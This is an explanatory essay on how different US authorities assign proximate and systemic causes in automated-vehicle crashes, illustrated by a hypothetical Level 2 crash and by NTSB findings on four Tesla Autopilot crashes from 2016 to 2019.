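# Proximate and systemic causes in the investigation of automated vehicle crashes

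## Who decides what caused a crash, and what they mean by cause

Automated vehicles are road vehicles that do some or all of the driving themselves. Since 2016, some have been in crashes that killed or injured people. In the United States, one such crash can involve the police, a prosecutor, the civil courts and two federal agencies. These bodies often agree on what happened but name different causes, sometimes because they have different evidence, but often because they mean different things by "cause".

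In everyday and investigative use, a *proximate cause* is the act or failure closest in time to the crash, commonly something a driver did or failed to do. A *systemic cause* is a condition in design, management, staffing or regulation that made the crash, or the last error before it, more likely.

In a hypothetical crash, a man is driving home at dusk on a four-lane road with a 55 mph limit. His car has a system that keeps it in its lane and maintains its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. He has used it on this road every working day for eight months without trouble. The owner's manual restricts the system to limited-access highways, but the software lets him switch it on wherever the cameras detect lane markings. A message arrives on his phone, and he reads it for six seconds while the car travels about 480 feet. The car's *driver monitoring*, the sensors and alerts meant to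 detect and correct inattention, checks only for a hand on the wheel, and he has one there. Ahead, a delivery van with a flat tyre is stopped in the lane because the road has no shoulder. Its driver is crouching behind it and has not put out a warning triangle. The system does not brake. The man looks up and brakes for less than a second before his car hits and kills the van's driver.

Engineers would class the car's system as *partial driving automation*, which is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The level determines who has to watch the road. At Level 2, according to the definitions in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human must stay "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A system at Levels 3 to 5 is an *automated driving system*,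 or ADS, which does the whole driving task in at least some conditions. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take back control. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over while it operates within its limits, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. A prototype still counts as an ADS when an employee, the *vehicle operator*, sits in the driver's seat to watch it and take over when it fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's hands-free system are Level 2. The test vehicle that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, had an ADS, and so do robotaxis.

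### One crash, five questions

The police officer at the scene wants to know who broke a traffic rule. She has the wreckage, the skid marks, a phone and perhaps a witness. She would probably report driver inattention and briefly mention the missing warning triangle. She has no practical way to find out what the car's cameras registered.

A prosecutor starts from her report and asks whose conduct, if anyone's, was criminal, and whether it could be proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A glance at a phone is careless, but six seconds of reading at 55 mph might support a more serious charge, and the phone's records would be strong evidence for it. The engineers decided years earlier, in meetings, to let the system run outside limited-access highways, and a prosecutor would find it much harder to tie the death to the guilty mind of any one of them.

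The van driver's family can sue, and a civil court then decides who must pay. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and the court need not blame only one party. Under *comparative fault*, a jury divides responsibility among the parties by percentage, so the man, the carmaker and the van's driver might each receive a share. A jury divided responsibility this way after a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

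The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, would ask whether the car has a safety defect, meaning an unreasonable risk arising from its design, construction or performance. The evidence would come mostly from how often other cars of the same model have also run into stationary vehicles, so this one driver is of limited interest. If NHTSA finds a defect, it can require the maker to recall the cars.

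The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, looks for what would prevent the next crash. It might cite the driver's inattention, along with a driver-monitoring system that a hand resting on the wheel could satisfy, software that did not enforce the limits stated in the manual, and a road without a shoulder.

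All five answers could be correct at once. They become misleading when someone uses them outside their original setting, for instance by citing the officer's "driver inattention" as proof that the car had no defect, even though she never looked for one.

### Legal terms that sound alike

Lawyers also use the term "proximate cause", but they mean a cause connected closely enough to the harm to carry liability, even if it occurred years earlier. Courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct and whether it was a sufficiently foreseeable result. More than one act can meet this test. A court might therefore treat the carmaker's decision about where its system would switch on as a proximate cause, while safety investigators classify the same decision as a systemic cause.

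*Probable cause* is even more confusing, because it has unrelated meanings in criminal law and in NTSB reports. In criminal law it means reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime, enough to justify an arrest or an indictment. The NTSB uses the term for its formal statement of what caused an accident. It can therefore name a driver's inattention as the probable cause of a crash without accusing anyone of an offence. A grand jury can likewise indict a driver without explaining the crash. The NTSB usually follows its statement of probable cause with a list of *contributing factors*, which are conditions that helped cause the crash.

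The Board has to judge how to order that statement. For the invented crash, it could write that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, with the weak monitoring as a contributing factor. Or it could write that the probable cause was the driver's inattention *due to* his overreliance on the automation, which the car's design permitted. Both versions rest on the same facts, but a newspaper would probably print a different headline for each.

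"Overreliance" reflects a well-known habit of attention called *automation complacency*, in which a person monitors an automated system less well, typically because it seldom fails and checking it rarely turns up a problem. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash in Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The man in the example is still responsible, since he knew the rule and picked up the phone anyway, but there is reason to expect that other people would do the same after eight uneventful months in the same car.

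### What the NTSB can do, and what it cannot

The NTSB investigates only selected highway crashes. According to its *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees to cover about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 more in rail, highway, marine and pipeline transport combined. It therefore doesn't investigate most crashes of partly automated cars, and for many of them the police report is the fullest public account.

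When the NTSB does investigate, it has strong powers to gather facts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigators can enter the scene, take wreckage and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can subpoena medical records and personal electronic devices, and they alone decide how and when to test the evidence. An NTSB investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected. State and local police may continue their own inquiries and must give the NTSB their results, but neither they nor any other agency may take part in determining the probable cause.

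Section 831.4 of the same regulations limits the purpose for which the NTSB can use these powers. Its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and investigators do not conduct them to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". The Board prints a similar disclaimer in its reports. This limit especially affects who takes part in an investigation and what happens to the report afterwards, although a driver who reads that the probable cause was his "failure" to monitor the road may see little difference between that finding and blame.

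The investigator in charge may make an organisation a *party* to the investigation if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply technical staff. In the invented crash, the parties would almost certainly include the carmaker, whose engineers know how to read the car's logs. A party's staff help to collect the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. They do not take part in the analysis or in writing the report, but the party may submit its own proposed findings and probable cause, which the NTSB places in the public file. The Board then deliberates in a public meeting, where the parties may not speak to it.

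The obvious objection is that a firm with a great deal to lose is helping to investigate itself. The rules partly address this. Lawyers may not represent a party, and neither may anyone who also acts for claimants or insurers. Parties may not release investigative information themselves, and the NTSB can expel a party that withholds evidence. But the arrangement favors the carmaker, whose engineers take part in the investigation. The van driver's family would be unlikely to qualify as a party, because it has no product involved and no technical staff to lend. Still, investigators would often learn less if they had to decode a carmaker's proprietary data without its help.

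Under 49 USC 1154(b), no part of a Board report may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. So the family's lawyer could show a jury the NTSB's record of what the car's cameras had logged, but would have to persuade the jury of its meaning without using the Board's conclusions. The statute mentions only civil actions for damages, not criminal trials.

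The NTSB issues safety recommendations but "has no authority to require implementation" of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, to answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days, but the answer can be a refusal. If the Board recommended that carmakers replace hand-on-wheel sensing with cameras that track the driver's eyes, they would not have to comply.

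### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA can compel action, but it must learn about crashes before it can look for patterns in them. Its older reporting rules were poorly suited to this. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers' reports arrived quarterly, did not identify cars with automation, and covered a death only if someone was already alleging a defect. In 2021, NHTSA issued a standing order requiring named manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and it has amended the order three times since. The current version, issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, 2025, and requires reporting for three years from its issue date.

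A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its Level 2 system or ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. It must report within five days of learning of a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed, and the company must report many lesser collisions monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Penalties for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

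Touching the brake switches off many driver-assistance systems, so a company could leave out the invented crash by counting only those in which the system was running at the instant of impact. Under the order's 30-second window, the company must report the crash because the system was on until the last second.

The resulting data can flag a possible safety problem but are poor for comparing companies. In *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies must report information whether or not they have verified it or agree with it, and that they need not report how many vehicles they have on the road or how many miles those vehicles travel. A maker whose cars transmit data after every crash will appear to have more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the vehicle was within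 the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. In the invented case, the carmaker could try to withhold the fact that the man was driving on a road the manual excluded.

### Three models of an accident

An investigator needs some idea of what an accident is. The simplest model is a chain of events: the tyre goes flat, the van stops in the lane, a message arrives, the man reads it, the system fails to brake, the car strikes. Without any one of these events, the crash would not have happened. The model helps the investigator get the order of events right, and it suits a court, which has to connect a particular act to a particular harm. But it gives no rule for how far back to go, and the events nearest the crash are the easiest to document. The maker's choice of a cheap sensor may be left out because it didn't happen at any particular moment that evening.

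The British psychologist James Reason proposed thinking in layers of defence instead. In what became known as his Swiss cheese model, each protection is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes open suddenly when someone at the front line makes an error. Others are latent, and may have been there for years because of a decision by a designer or manager. In the example, the slices are the man's attention, the driver monitoring, the automatic braking, the limit on where the system will engage, and a shoulder for broken-down vehicles, and each had a hole. *Safety redundancy* means having an extra layer that can prevent harm when another fails, and the model makes its absence easy to spot. The model can also mislead, because it doesn't show how the layers in a partly automated car affect one another. The more reliably the automation drives, the less the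 human watches, so improving one layer can weaken another.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out the view of Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and pioneer of system safety, that accidents are failures of control. In her view, safety depends on constraints, such as that the car must not travel at speed with nobody watching the road, and on controllers that enforce them. A controller may be a driver, software, a company or a regulator. Each needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback about what is happening, and a working model of the thing it controls, and accidents often occur when that model no longer matches reality. The man thought the car would stop for vans, and the car's model of him recorded only a hand on the wheel. If the carmaker had no feedback about customers who used the system on ordinary roads, it could not have enforced its own manual. Leveson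 therefore concludes that operator error is "a product of the environment in which it occurs" and that reducing it requires changing that environment. Dobbe connects the habit of blaming operators with *hindsight bias*, in which investigators dwell on what the person did wrong and neglect what made sense to that person at the time.

Of the three approaches, Leveson's yields the longest list of things to fix, which makes it attractive to a body that wants to prevent the next crash. It is less helpful to a court. Even if every level of control failed a little, including the regulator, a jury still has to decide what this driver owes, and it cannot award damages against "the environment". A prosecutor may also fairly ask why this man did what others managed not to do, since most people with the same phone in the same car would have got home safely that night. That does not refute Leveson, whose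 question is how to lower the odds of a crash.

### The 94 percent figure

The best-known claim in the subject, that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, is based on a chain-of-events model. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, traces similar statements to a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6 percent of accidents. The 94 percent figure comes from a two-page factsheet, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which summarises a survey the agency ran from July 2005 to December 2007.

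NHTSA's researchers went to the scenes of crashes involving light vehicles and collected data on 5,470 of them, weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide. For each crash they recorded what the vehicle had been doing, the *critical pre-crash event* that led to the first impact, the *critical reason* for that event, and any associated factors that probably made a crash more likely. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the last event in the chain that made the crash unavoidable. Researchers normally assigned one per crash, to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. They assigned 94 percent to drivers, give or take 2.2 points, and about 2 percent each to vehicles and the environment. In the remaining 2 percent, the reason was unknown.

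Each crash was assigned only one critical reason, so a crash assigned to the driver could not also be assigned to the brakes or the road, however much they contributed. The share assigned to vehicles was probably also low because the researchers made no detailed inspections and judged vehicles mainly by looking at the outside. They found chiefly worn tyres and bad brakes, and NHTSA cautioned that the result might not reflect internal faults.

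The agency wrote that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault to the driver, vehicle or environment. This caution is easy to miss, however, because it comes several paragraphs after the factsheet's opening summary, which gives the 94 percent figure and describes the critical reason as "the last event in the crash causal chain".

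Companies developing automated vehicles have claimed that because people cause 94 percent of crashes, a car without a human driver should prevent 94 percent of them. Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) report this claim in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* and show why it is wrong. The driver category includes drunk and reckless driving, but also "inadequate surveillance" and false assumptions about what other road users would do, and a computer can fail in those ways too. In one of their examples, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic hidden by a queue of other vehicles. Even if an oncoming driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, which is fast, the turn is certain to be safe only when the oncoming traffic is travelling at about 17 mph or less. If a person turned and crashed there, the survey would probably have recorded a driver error, but a machine with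 perfect sensors could see no further from behind the same queue. Shetty and colleagues estimate that overt human error, such as impaired driving or breaking traffic rules, causes about 50 percent of crashes. That is a rough figure taken from earlier work, in a paper that argues for radio links between vehicles, but it is a more sensible starting point than 94 percent.

The survey still shows that about 41 percent of the crashes assigned to drivers involved recognition errors such as distraction and inattention, and that in another 7 percent the driver had typically fallen asleep. A machine does not get distracted or fall asleep, so it should prevent many of these crashes if it drives competently in other respects. How many it prevents depends on the errors it makes instead, which a survey from 2007 could not measure.

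People have repeated NHTSA's 94 percent figure without the agency's caution about it. In *The 94% Solution* (2020), the transport news site Streetsblog USA complained that organisations were still citing human error as the cause of crashes, and named the US Transportation Secretary as the leading offender. *Statistically Significant*, a blog post by the law firm Nelson Law, recounts that after a partner shared an article linking 94 percent of serious crashes to human error, one commenter called the statistic propaganda and another thought it too low. In Maine, a resident supporting a bill wrote to the legislature that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, and that no data suggest vehicle inspections make roads safer. The file containing this testimony also includes a copy of NHTSA's factsheet, in which the agency explains that nobody inspected the vehicles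 in detail.

A researcher using the survey's method on the invented crash would record that the car was travelling straight ahead and that the critical event was a stationary van in its lane. The researcher would assign the critical reason to the driver, as a recognition error caused by internal distraction. The missing shoulder could be listed as an associated factor, but the 94 percent figure does not take those factors into account. The published categories for vehicle faults are tyres and wheels, brakes, steering and engine, and other or unknown problems. After inspecting the outside of the car, the researcher would have no reason to tick any of them.

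## Four Tesla Autopilot crashes, 2016 to 2019: how the NTSB's account of cause changed

Between May 2016 and March 2019, four Teslas crashed with Autopilot switched on, and none of their drivers braked or steered away. Three of the drivers died. The NTSB investigated all four crashes and published its findings between 2017 and 2020. In every statement of probable cause, it said the driver had relied too much on the automation, but the roles it assigned to the software, the company and the regulator differed from crash to crash.

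Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held the speed the driver had set, slowed behind a vehicle ahead, and sped up again when the lane was clear. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were separate systems, available whether or not Autopilot was on. Autopilot checked that the driver was engaged by measuring torque, the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel. If it measured none for long enough, which could be several minutes, it displayed a message, then sounded chimes, and finally brought the car to a stop.

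### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On a clear afternoon, a man was driving a Model S east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway that side roads and driveways join directly. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The NTSB calculated in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla's driver had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, when he set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. He did not brake or steer. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning gave no alert, and the emergency braking did not activate. The car's logs contain no sign that its sensors had identified the truck. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof.

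Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes, but never reached the second, louder chime. The driver seems to have touched the wheel mainly when the car prompted him, and the car required only a touch. The NTSB could not determine what he was doing instead of watching the road. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, though crash damage made the tests on his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

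### Three official answers to one crash

The Florida Highway Patrol ended its investigation in December 2016 by citing the truck driver for failing to yield, a non-criminal traffic violation. His blood had tested positive for THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but the trooper overseeing the blood draw saw no sign of impairment, and the NTSB could not tell whether the drug had affected his driving. The truck driver had to yield to an oncoming car whether or not he was impaired or the car was on Autopilot, so the citation depended on neither.

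NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016 and closed it the following January without finding a defect. *ODI Resume* (2017), the agency's closing report, deals first with emergency braking. NHTSA had asked a dozen carmakers whether their systems could respond to a vehicle crossing the car's path, and none had designed them to do so in models up to 2016. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to crossing traffic. Tesla's emergency braking had therefore performed as designed, and about as well as other carmakers' systems.

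NHTSA then examined the driver's role. Under US case law, a risk that arises from misuse can count as a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable, so it was not enough for Tesla to answer that the man should have been watching. NHTSA ordered the company to explain which kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. They had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used the system in unsuitable conditions, and NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk. By then Tesla had also released an update that locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they kept ignoring its warnings.

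NHTSA also calculated that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This is weak evidence about Autopilot because the figure counts every mile driven after installation, including miles driven by hand, and only about a third of the cars had been driven before installation.

The NTSB reached its own conclusion in September 2017. It first cited the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

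Most of these findings are compatible. The truck driver broke the rule, the car worked as Tesla had designed it, and the design let the Tesla's driver travel for nearly six minutes at a stretch without the car detecting his hands on the wheel. The police needed only the first fact. NHTSA compared the car with its specification and with its competitors, and a car can pass both tests even when the specification is flawed. The NTSB was free to criticise the specification.

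The two federal agencies disagreed about the steering-wheel check. NHTSA counted it among the safeguards that made misuse an acceptable risk, while the NTSB found that it was "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". NHTSA's view was reasonable if the Williston driver was a rare exception, but not if thousands of owners were driving as he did, and the logs of one car could not show which was true. NHTSA came close to conceding the point when it described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable".

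Board member Christopher Hart added a statement to the Williston report, which the Board's chairman joined. He accepted that people attribute more than 90 percent of crashes to driver error, and thought automation could eventually save tens of thousands of lives. But he considered this crash an example of engineers adding automation "because we can", without enough thought for the person using it. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that its restriction of Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. He also thought the name Autopilot might lead the public to believe they need not pay attention. NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation.

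### Culver City, California, January 2018

The second crash injured nobody. A 47-year-old man was commuting in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, where a fire truck was parked diagonally across it with its emergency lights on. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), his Model S was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before impact, that vehicle changed lanes, exposing the fire truck. The Tesla no longer detected a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated toward its set speed of 80 mph. It detected a stationary object and sounded a warning 0.49 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The emergency braking did not activate, and the car hit the fire truck at 31 mph.

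The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he never saw the fire truck. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or other device. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he was using an app. He had not read the owner's manual that came with the car. It contained a warning about almost exactly this situation, in which the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one.

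The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, and gave no hands-off warning in that time. Below 25 mph on a divided highway, Tesla's software waited ten minutes before issuing one.

The NTSB named the driver's lack of response first, but this time it included "the Tesla's Autopilot design, which permitted the driver to disengage" in the probable cause. Because semicolons separate the clauses, a reader could take the design either as a cause of the crash in its own right or as a reason for the driver's lack of response. Either way, it ranks higher than it did at Williston. The last clause cites the driver's use of the system against the manufacturer's guidance. This must refer to how he supervised the car, or failed to, rather than to the road, because Tesla considered Interstate 405 suitable for Autopilot.

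### Mountain View, California, March 2018

Two months later, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane. A 38-year-old software engineer at Apple was driving to work on US-101 in a Model X, following another car at about 65 mph. Ahead of him a carpool exit split off to the left. Between the exit and his own lane lay a *gore*, a widening triangle of paved road that traffic is not supposed to enter, with a concrete barrier at its far end. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's logs:

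| Time before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | Followed the car ahead at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet behind it | No braking |
| 5.9 seconds (560 feet) | Steered left, toward the gore, without an alert | No detectable force on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds (375 feet) | Lost track of the car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph toward the set speed of 75 | No detectable force on the wheel |
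| Impact | Hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph, with no collision warning or emergency braking | No braking or steering |

Investigators never established exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line on the right side of the gore had faded, and Tesla's engineers guessed that the software had briefly lost its lane or followed the stronger line on the left. Low sun was shining toward the camera, but investigators who drove the route could see the lines. The collision warning and emergency braking did not respond because Tesla, like most carmakers, had designed them to recognise vehicles, not roadside equipment.

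The evidence against the driver is stronger here than at Williston. A strategy game was the frontmost app on his phone when he crashed, and data use in the preceding 11.5 minutes was consistent with online play. The game was also active in the logs on the four previous mornings, at the hour when he drove to work. His wife said he never played while driving, and investigators could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone. Still, the NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

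He also knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash he texted a friend, in Chinese, that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show two earlier occasions, apparently near the same gore, when Autosteer pulled left and he corrected it within two seconds with his hands on the wheel. A prosecutor or a defence lawyer for Tesla would emphasise that he had seen the danger and had shown that an attentive driver could deal with it. But the same records show the software making a similar error at least three times in about a month, and a driver who has to catch a repeated error every time will eventually miss it.

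The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations". It then adds the driver's lack of response, which the NTSB attributed to distraction and overreliance on the system. The NTSB listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. During the final 15 minutes of the drive, the driver took his hands off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds and received no warning. In those driving conditions, the software allowed three minutes with hands off the wheel before it issued one.

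### The barrier and the phone

A steel cushion called a crash attenuator shielded the end of the barrier. It telescopes when a car hits it, slowing the car gradually, and must then be repaired or replaced. Eleven days before the crash, a Toyota Prius had hit this one at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The California Highway Patrol attended but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transport department, although policy required it to. Caltrans workers came across the damage eight days after the Prius crash. Their supervisor had to locate a replacement while crews were working 12-hour storm shifts, so the workers put out cones and a plastic barricade. Caltrans replaced the attenuator three days after the Tesla hit it.

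The NTSB concluded from crash tests and from the Prius collision that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. In its statement, the NTSB blames the Highway Patrol's failure to report and "systemic problems" in Caltrans's maintenance division only for the severity of his injuries. The distinction is sound, because a working attenuator would not have kept the car in its lane. But the importance given to each cause depends on the event an investigator sets out to explain. An inquiry into the death instead of the crash might have ranked the broken attenuator among the main causes.

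Earlier crashes justified the word "systemic". Vehicles had damaged this attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, and a fatal crash in November 2015 had also involved an attenuator that was already broken. In 2016 a coach hit another damaged attenuator on US-101, in San Jose, 44 days after an earlier collision had disabled it. After that crash, the Board had asked Caltrans to fix its system for tracking repairs.

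The NTSB discussed Apple, the driver's employer, in its analysis and recommendations but not in the probable cause. Apple had issued the phone for work and had no policy on using phones while driving. The NTSB recommended that it adopt a ban, citing data from an employers' road-safety group in which companies with strict, enforced bans had fewer crashes. It claimed only that a policy "may have" prevented the driver's use of the phone. The case for treating the lack of a policy as a cause is weak. The driver was in his own car, playing a game, in a state that already prohibited holding and operating a phone at the wheel, and someone who disregards the law may disregard his employer too. Companies that enforce phone bans probably also manage other risks well, which could also explain their fewer crashes.

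The Board's recommendation to phone makers is better supported. It asked Apple and eight others to make phones disable distracting functions automatically in a moving vehicle. Apple already offered a setting that silenced messages while the owner was driving, but a survey found that only about one in five iPhone owners had set it to turn on automatically. As it had asked of Tesla, the Board wanted phone makers to build the restriction into the product instead of leaving it to the user.

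### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

The fourth crash closely resembled the first. Shortly after 6 a.m., a truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway onto US-441 without stopping. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) estimates the truck's speed at 11 mph, based on video from the Tesla's forward camera. The Tesla, a Model 3 travelling south, hit the side of the trailer, passed beneath it and lost its roof. The 50-year-old driver died, and the car coasted about 1,680 feet before stopping.

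According to the Board's preliminary findings in 2019, the Delray Beach car was traveling at about 68 mph. The driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before impact, and for nearly eight of those seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel. Neither he nor the car took evasive action. The Williston driver had barely touched the wheel for most of an hour, which is good evidence of overreliance, but ten seconds is much weaker evidence. The Delray Beach driver may have looked away because Autopilot was on, or he may have been about to do so anyway.

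### The four statements side by side

The table gives the four statements in the order of the crashes, which is also roughly the order in which the NTSB issued them.

| Crash | Named first | The Tesla driver | Autopilot's design | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver's failure to yield | Probable cause: inattention due to overreliance | Contributed to the driver's overreliance | None |
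| Culver City, 2018 | Tesla driver's lack of response | Probable cause: inattention, overreliance and use against guidance | Part of the probable cause | None |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steering into the gore | Probable cause: distraction and overreliance | Steering limits in the probable cause; weak monitoring a contributing factor | Highway Patrol and Caltrans, for the severity of the injuries |
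| Delray Beach, 2019 | Truck driver's failure to yield | Probable cause: inattention due to overreliance | Contributing factor, with Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use it | NHTSA, as a contributing factor |

The design returns to being a contributing factor in the last row, so the table does not show a steady shift of blame from drivers to Tesla. Some of the variation reflects differences between the crashes. In both Florida cases a truck driver failed to give way, and the Board listed him first. At Culver City no other driver had failed to give way, so the Board listed the Tesla's driver first. At Mountain View the software created the danger, so it made sense to begin there.

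Williston and Delray Beach make the fairest comparison because the two crashes were so alike. The NTSB gave the probable cause in almost the same words for both, but it changed the list of contributing factors. For Williston, it wrote in 2017 that Autopilot's design "permitted" the driver to use it in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance. In the Delray Beach statement, which it reprinted in its Mountain View report, the NTSB cited Tesla itself for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also cited NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that carmakers impose such limits.

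The most likely explanation is that the Board made recommendations between the two crashes. After Williston, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to suitable conditions, and that NHTSA find a way to verify that they had. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA had satisfied the Board by the time it decided the Delray Beach case. Their inaction might have passed for an oversight in 2016, but by 2019 they had failed to act on a specific warning about this kind of crash.

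The NTSB did not mention NHTSA in its statement of probable cause for the Mountain View crash, but it severely criticized the agency in the same report's findings. It called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur, and found that the agency's defect investigators had failed to examine Autopilot's design thoroughly.

### Hands, eyes and roads

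The Board's case against the design had two parts, the first of which concerned the use of steering torque as a measure of driver engagement. Driving is mainly a visual task, and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The system may also fail to detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel. The Culver City driver said he usually kept a light touch on the bottom of the wheel, but his car detected his hands for only 78 seconds in 29 minutes of Autopilot use.

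Even a perfect hand detector would have been too slow at the warning intervals Tesla had chosen. NHTSA found that most of the Autopilot crashes it reviewed had developed in less than three or four seconds. Tesla shortened the intervals after Mountain View, but a driver at 90 mph could still go ten seconds, or a quarter of a mile, before the first alert. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied, so the longer intervals elsewhere were a choice rather than a technical limit. Mercedes, BMW, Audi, Volvo and Infiniti also measured torque, but by 2017 Cadillac had announced a car with a camera that tracked the driver's head. Later crashes involving Ford's hands-free system would test that approach.

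The other part of the case was that Autopilot would switch on wherever it could detect lane markings, although Tesla's instructions described a narrower set of conditions, called the *operational design domain*. The car often had the information to enforce those conditions. On the Williston trip, it classified one two-lane road as "non-preferred" and capped Autopilot's speed there at 5 mph over the limit, but still allowed Autopilot to operate. Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would probably have prevented its use at Williston and Delray Beach, where trucks could cross the car's path, but not at Culver City or Mountain View, where the crashes happened on freeways. Better driver monitoring might have helped in all four crashes, though at Delray Beach it would have had only seconds to work.

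Tesla answered that it had told drivers what to do and that they remained responsible. The record supports the first claim. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. Before first using Autosteer, an owner had to accept a notice stating that it "does not make your vehicle autonomous", and the car reminded the driver to keep both hands on the wheel at each activation. NHTSA recorded Tesla's position that the driver decides whether a road is suitable. These drivers were not naive, either. The Mountain View driver watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, and the Culver City driver told investigators that the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself.

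This is a good argument for holding the drivers responsible, and a jury would later have to weigh a version of it after the crash in Key Largo. It is a much weaker argument that the design was adequate, because Tesla's engineers had predicted that drivers would stop paying attention, and the cars' logs then recorded them doing so, in one case for almost an entire journey. Even when it cleared Tesla, NHTSA acknowledged that drivers do not always read manuals and that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

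### From no defect to a recall

Of the six carmakers that received the NTSB's 2017 recommendation on driver monitoring, only Tesla did not officially respond, although it described its software changes to investigators during the later cases. In February 2020 the NTSB classified Tesla's response as unacceptable, both on monitoring and on limiting where Autopilot could operate. It classified NHTSA's response the same way because the agency had failed to verify such limits. It also asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot again and decide whether foreseeable misuse made it unreasonably dangerous.

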